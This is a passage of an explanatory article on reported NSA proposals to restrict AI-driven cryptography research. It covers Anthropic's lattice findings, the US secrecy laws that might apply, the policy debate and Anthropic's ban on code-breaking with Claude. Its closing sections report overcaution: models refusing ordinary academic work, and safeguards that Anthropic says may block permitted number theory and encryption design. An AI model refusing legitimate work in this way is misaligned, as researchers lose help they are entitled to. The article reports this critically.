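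Even this short statement revealed that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, that AI models can help find them and that the new post-quantum standards do not share them. This narrows the search for foreign researchers, much as the government's court filings in *The Progressive* case tacitly confirmed that Howard Morland's design was broadly right. But it would have been hard to persuade thousands of organizations to replace their encryption quickly without giving them a reason.

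#### The rules under consideration

On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three kinds of restriction and had shared its proposals with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking research.

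Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). It described its work with the companies as protecting their technology and staff from foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The statement is not quite a denial, because officials might sincerely believe that a pause in one narrow field does not slow technology in general.

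### Why Anthropic could publish its lattice results

Anthropic published a different set of cryptography results on November 30, while its own research was reportedly on hold. These results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be hard even for quantum computers, and several post-quantum standards depend on them. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards.

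The attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size *n*, its running time grows roughly like 2 raised to a fixed power of log *n*, whereas an exponential algorithm's grows like 2 raised to a multiple of *n*. This makes the attack much faster when *n* is very large. But encryption keys have a fixed and fairly modest size, at which an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can still take longer than an older one.

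The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, and a quantum computer far larger than any that can be built today. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

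Anthropic could therefore publish without helping anyone read other people's messages. It first shared the results with the review group and the US government, and no official seems to have publicly objected. Publication also had a clear benefit, because organizations are now adopting lattice methods and cryptographers need to know about any doubts before much more of the world's data depends on these methods.

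The withheld findings concern older encryption that much of the internet uses. An attacker who learned how to exploit them might benefit long before defenders could replace that encryption. The two sets of results are not equally dangerous, but they probably have the same legal status, since both are mathematics that private companies produced with their own models.

Anthropic published on cryptography during the pause, which is a little surprising. It may have made the lattice discoveries before October, or the pause may not have covered them. Researchers discussed the work in November at a closed meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026).

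Partial secrecy caused some trouble even with these fairly harmless results. Before Anthropic released the papers, a cryptic social media post by one of its researchers, Steve Weis, fueled rumors that the company had broken encryption. Once the papers were out, independent experts could explain why it had not. They cannot examine the withheld findings, so the public has to rely on the companies and the government to describe the danger accurately.

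### Which law could make the findings secret

Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) states that the NSA "directed" the companies to limit their research and that the agency's legal authority to do so is unclear. Other reports describe a request. The NSA needs no special authority to make a request, but companies can refuse it. If one decided to publish, the government would have to find a law that could prevent it.

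**The Atomic Energy Act** does not help, because it covers only nuclear subjects.

The executive order on classification covers cryptology, but the findings do not pass its government-control test because the companies made the discoveries themselves. This would be true even if the NSA had secretly known about the same weaknesses for years. The agency's own knowledge could be classified, but under the order that classification would not extend to a company's independent discovery. It would extend to such a discovery if the subject were nuclear weapons.

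The NSA can classify its own analysis of what the companies sent it. It would also have a much stronger claim to later work. If a small team at Anthropic continued the research under an NSA contract, or used secrets the agency had shared, officials could plausibly classify the results. The reported plan for cooperating teams with security clearances could therefore gradually bring private research under the order without any change in the law, though not the findings the companies had already made on their own.

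Section 798 of the federal criminal code is probably the closest thing to a secrecy law for cryptography. The section makes it a crime for anyone, including a private citizen, to knowingly and willfully publish classified information about the codes or cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government. Its definition of classified information covers whatever a US agency has "specifically designated" for restricted distribution for national security reasons, and does not mention who produced the information.

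An agency presumably needs authority from outside the section to designate the findings, and the executive order gives it none over purely private work, though a prosecutor could argue that the NSA's designation is enough. The section also concerns governments' own systems. A flaw in a public standard might count because governments use that standard too, but this reading would turn a law about official codes into one covering most of modern cryptography.

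The Invention Secrecy Act does not affect the companies unless they apply for a patent. They have little reason to patent a way of breaking encryption, and they could not patent a purely mathematical result.

Export controls are more promising for the government. The Commerce Department could try to require a license before a company shares its unpublished findings with any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, as it did in June for access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This would work reasonably well against private sharing but poorly against publication, because the controls exclude published information. Officials could narrow this exclusion, but that would invite the First Amendment challenges that encryption controls faced in the 1990s.

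A court order against publication would be possible in theory even without a specific statute. Under the test from the Pentagon Papers case, the government would probably have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A company's lawyers would quote the December 2 announcement, in which the government's own experts saw no immediate and widespread threat. The government could reply that secrecy is the only reason the threat is not immediate. This is a better argument than it had against *The Progressive*, since attackers could implement a mathematical method in software much faster than a country can build a hydrogen bomb. But a judge would still want to know how quickly an attacker could use the method, which might need years of further work.

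None of these laws clearly gives the NSA the right to see private research first. A contract or a new statute could grant that right. The administration's June order on reviewing frontier models does not grant it, because participation is voluntary and the order concerns models, not mathematical results.

These gaps have mattered little so far because the companies agreed to keep quiet. Informal pressure also has legal limits. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech the government dislikes but may not coerce them into it. An AI company might argue that the NSA's request was coercive because it came only months after the government had shut down Anthropic's newest products, but the companies have given no sign of wanting to sue.

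### How cryptographers could lose access to their own work

One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. To see a classified document, even the person who wrote it must have a clearance and need the information, and foreign citizens generally cannot get US clearances.

Suppose a French mathematician at an American AI company helps find a weakness in an encryption method. The company then moves the project into a government program, and officials classify the results. The company would have to remove the mathematician's access to the files, the code and the conversations with the model. The mathematician would still know the idea, but would find it very difficult to correct a mistake in the proof or build on it with colleagues. Writing about a related problem might also be risky, because people with clearances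 could not tell the mathematician which parts were secret.

The government's weak legal powers would not protect this mathematician much, because an employer can usually decide who works on a project and forbid employees to reveal trade secrets. If the company consents, officials do not need to prove that they have authority over private research. An independent academic in Paris would be in a much stronger position, since American classification does not directly bind people abroad. The academic could still lose access to a joint project with an American company, or to the models needed to continue it.

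AI companies employ experts from around the world, and Reuters expects that the proposed rules would force them either to seek exemptions or to restrict important research to Americans. Such restrictions would also leave fewer people able to check the work. This matters for claims about cryptography because a subtle mistake can invalidate an apparent break, and few people are qualified to find such mistakes.

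### Whether the government should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast released on December 6 that research into code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that encryption is something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how people conduct such work and "who sees what when".

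There is a good case for this view. A company that finds a way to break widely used encryption could harm people worldwide by publishing it, and its executives have no public mandate to weigh that harm. Replacing encryption is also slow. An executive order that Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than Altman on December 8 and suggested that governments and national laboratories might need to reserve certain dangerous AI capabilities for themselves, including breaking encryption, according to Grubbs.

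The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign AI companies can do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He is very likely right in the long run, since anyone with a good enough model can look for the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, which suggests a capable third laboratory could find them too.

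However, even temporary secrecy would do some good if, for example, it delayed foreign governments by a year and defenders used that year to replace the most important systems. Soghoian's objection is much stronger against an open-ended restriction on research than against withholding one dangerous method for a limited time.

#### What a pause costs defenders

The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is about two-thirds of that lead, but Anthropic probably lost less ground than this suggests, even if Chinese laboratories were working steadily on the same mathematics. The 90 days refer to the models' general abilities, which American companies have continued to improve, so a paused team could return to the problem with a better model. During the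 pause, though, any weakness the team might have found stays open to attackers who discover it.

Although Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly agreed to the pause, they made a similar point in their joint statement. They test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry representatives and independent experts have also argued that controls would damage national security.

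Withholding the details of a known weakness probably harms defenders less than stopping the search for new weaknesses. A bank can already protect itself by switching to post-quantum encryption, without knowing exactly what is wrong with its current system. The details matter more to organizations that cannot switch yet. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure. Outsiders cannot tell how much these would help against the withheld findings, because that depends on how the weaknesses work.

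Giving the NSA a first look raises a further problem because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting American ones. It might want to use a new weakness against foreign governments before telling anyone to fix it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the 2013 revelations that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating keys, which the government later withdrew. He also recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 Clinton administration proposal for an encryption system that would have let the government read messages. The independent researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system.

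These examples strongly support independent research, because outsiders found problems that the government had missed or hidden. In 2026 the NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected. But outsiders cannot tell how long it waited after learning of the weaknesses, because the companies will not give the dates. A fixed deadline for warning defenders would make a right to a first look easier to accept, but no such deadline appears in accounts of the NSA's proposals.

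### Anthropic's ban on breaking encryption with Claude

One of the proposed restrictions has partly taken effect without any government rule. On December 8, Anthropic banned all its customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep it secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that the safeguards cover three of Anthropic's models and apply even to the security professionals in its Cyber Verification Program. Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or find bugs in encryption software.

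Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus model. That is reassuring for most customers, but cryptographers are such a small share of Claude's users that the safeguards could block much of their work and still affect only a few sessions in 100,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new encryption and research in number theory.

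Grubbs writes that even before the ban, colleagues had told him frontier models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He also worries that engineers will lose the models' help just when they need it to find vulnerable systems and design replacements.

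Because Anthropic made this rule for its own product, the rule is not a prior restraint unless the government coerced the company. Cryptographers remain free to publish anything they discover by other means. They can also use open-weight models, including Chinese ones, which the rule does not cover. If those models become good enough, the ban will mainly affect researchers who want to use Claude openly and follow its rules.
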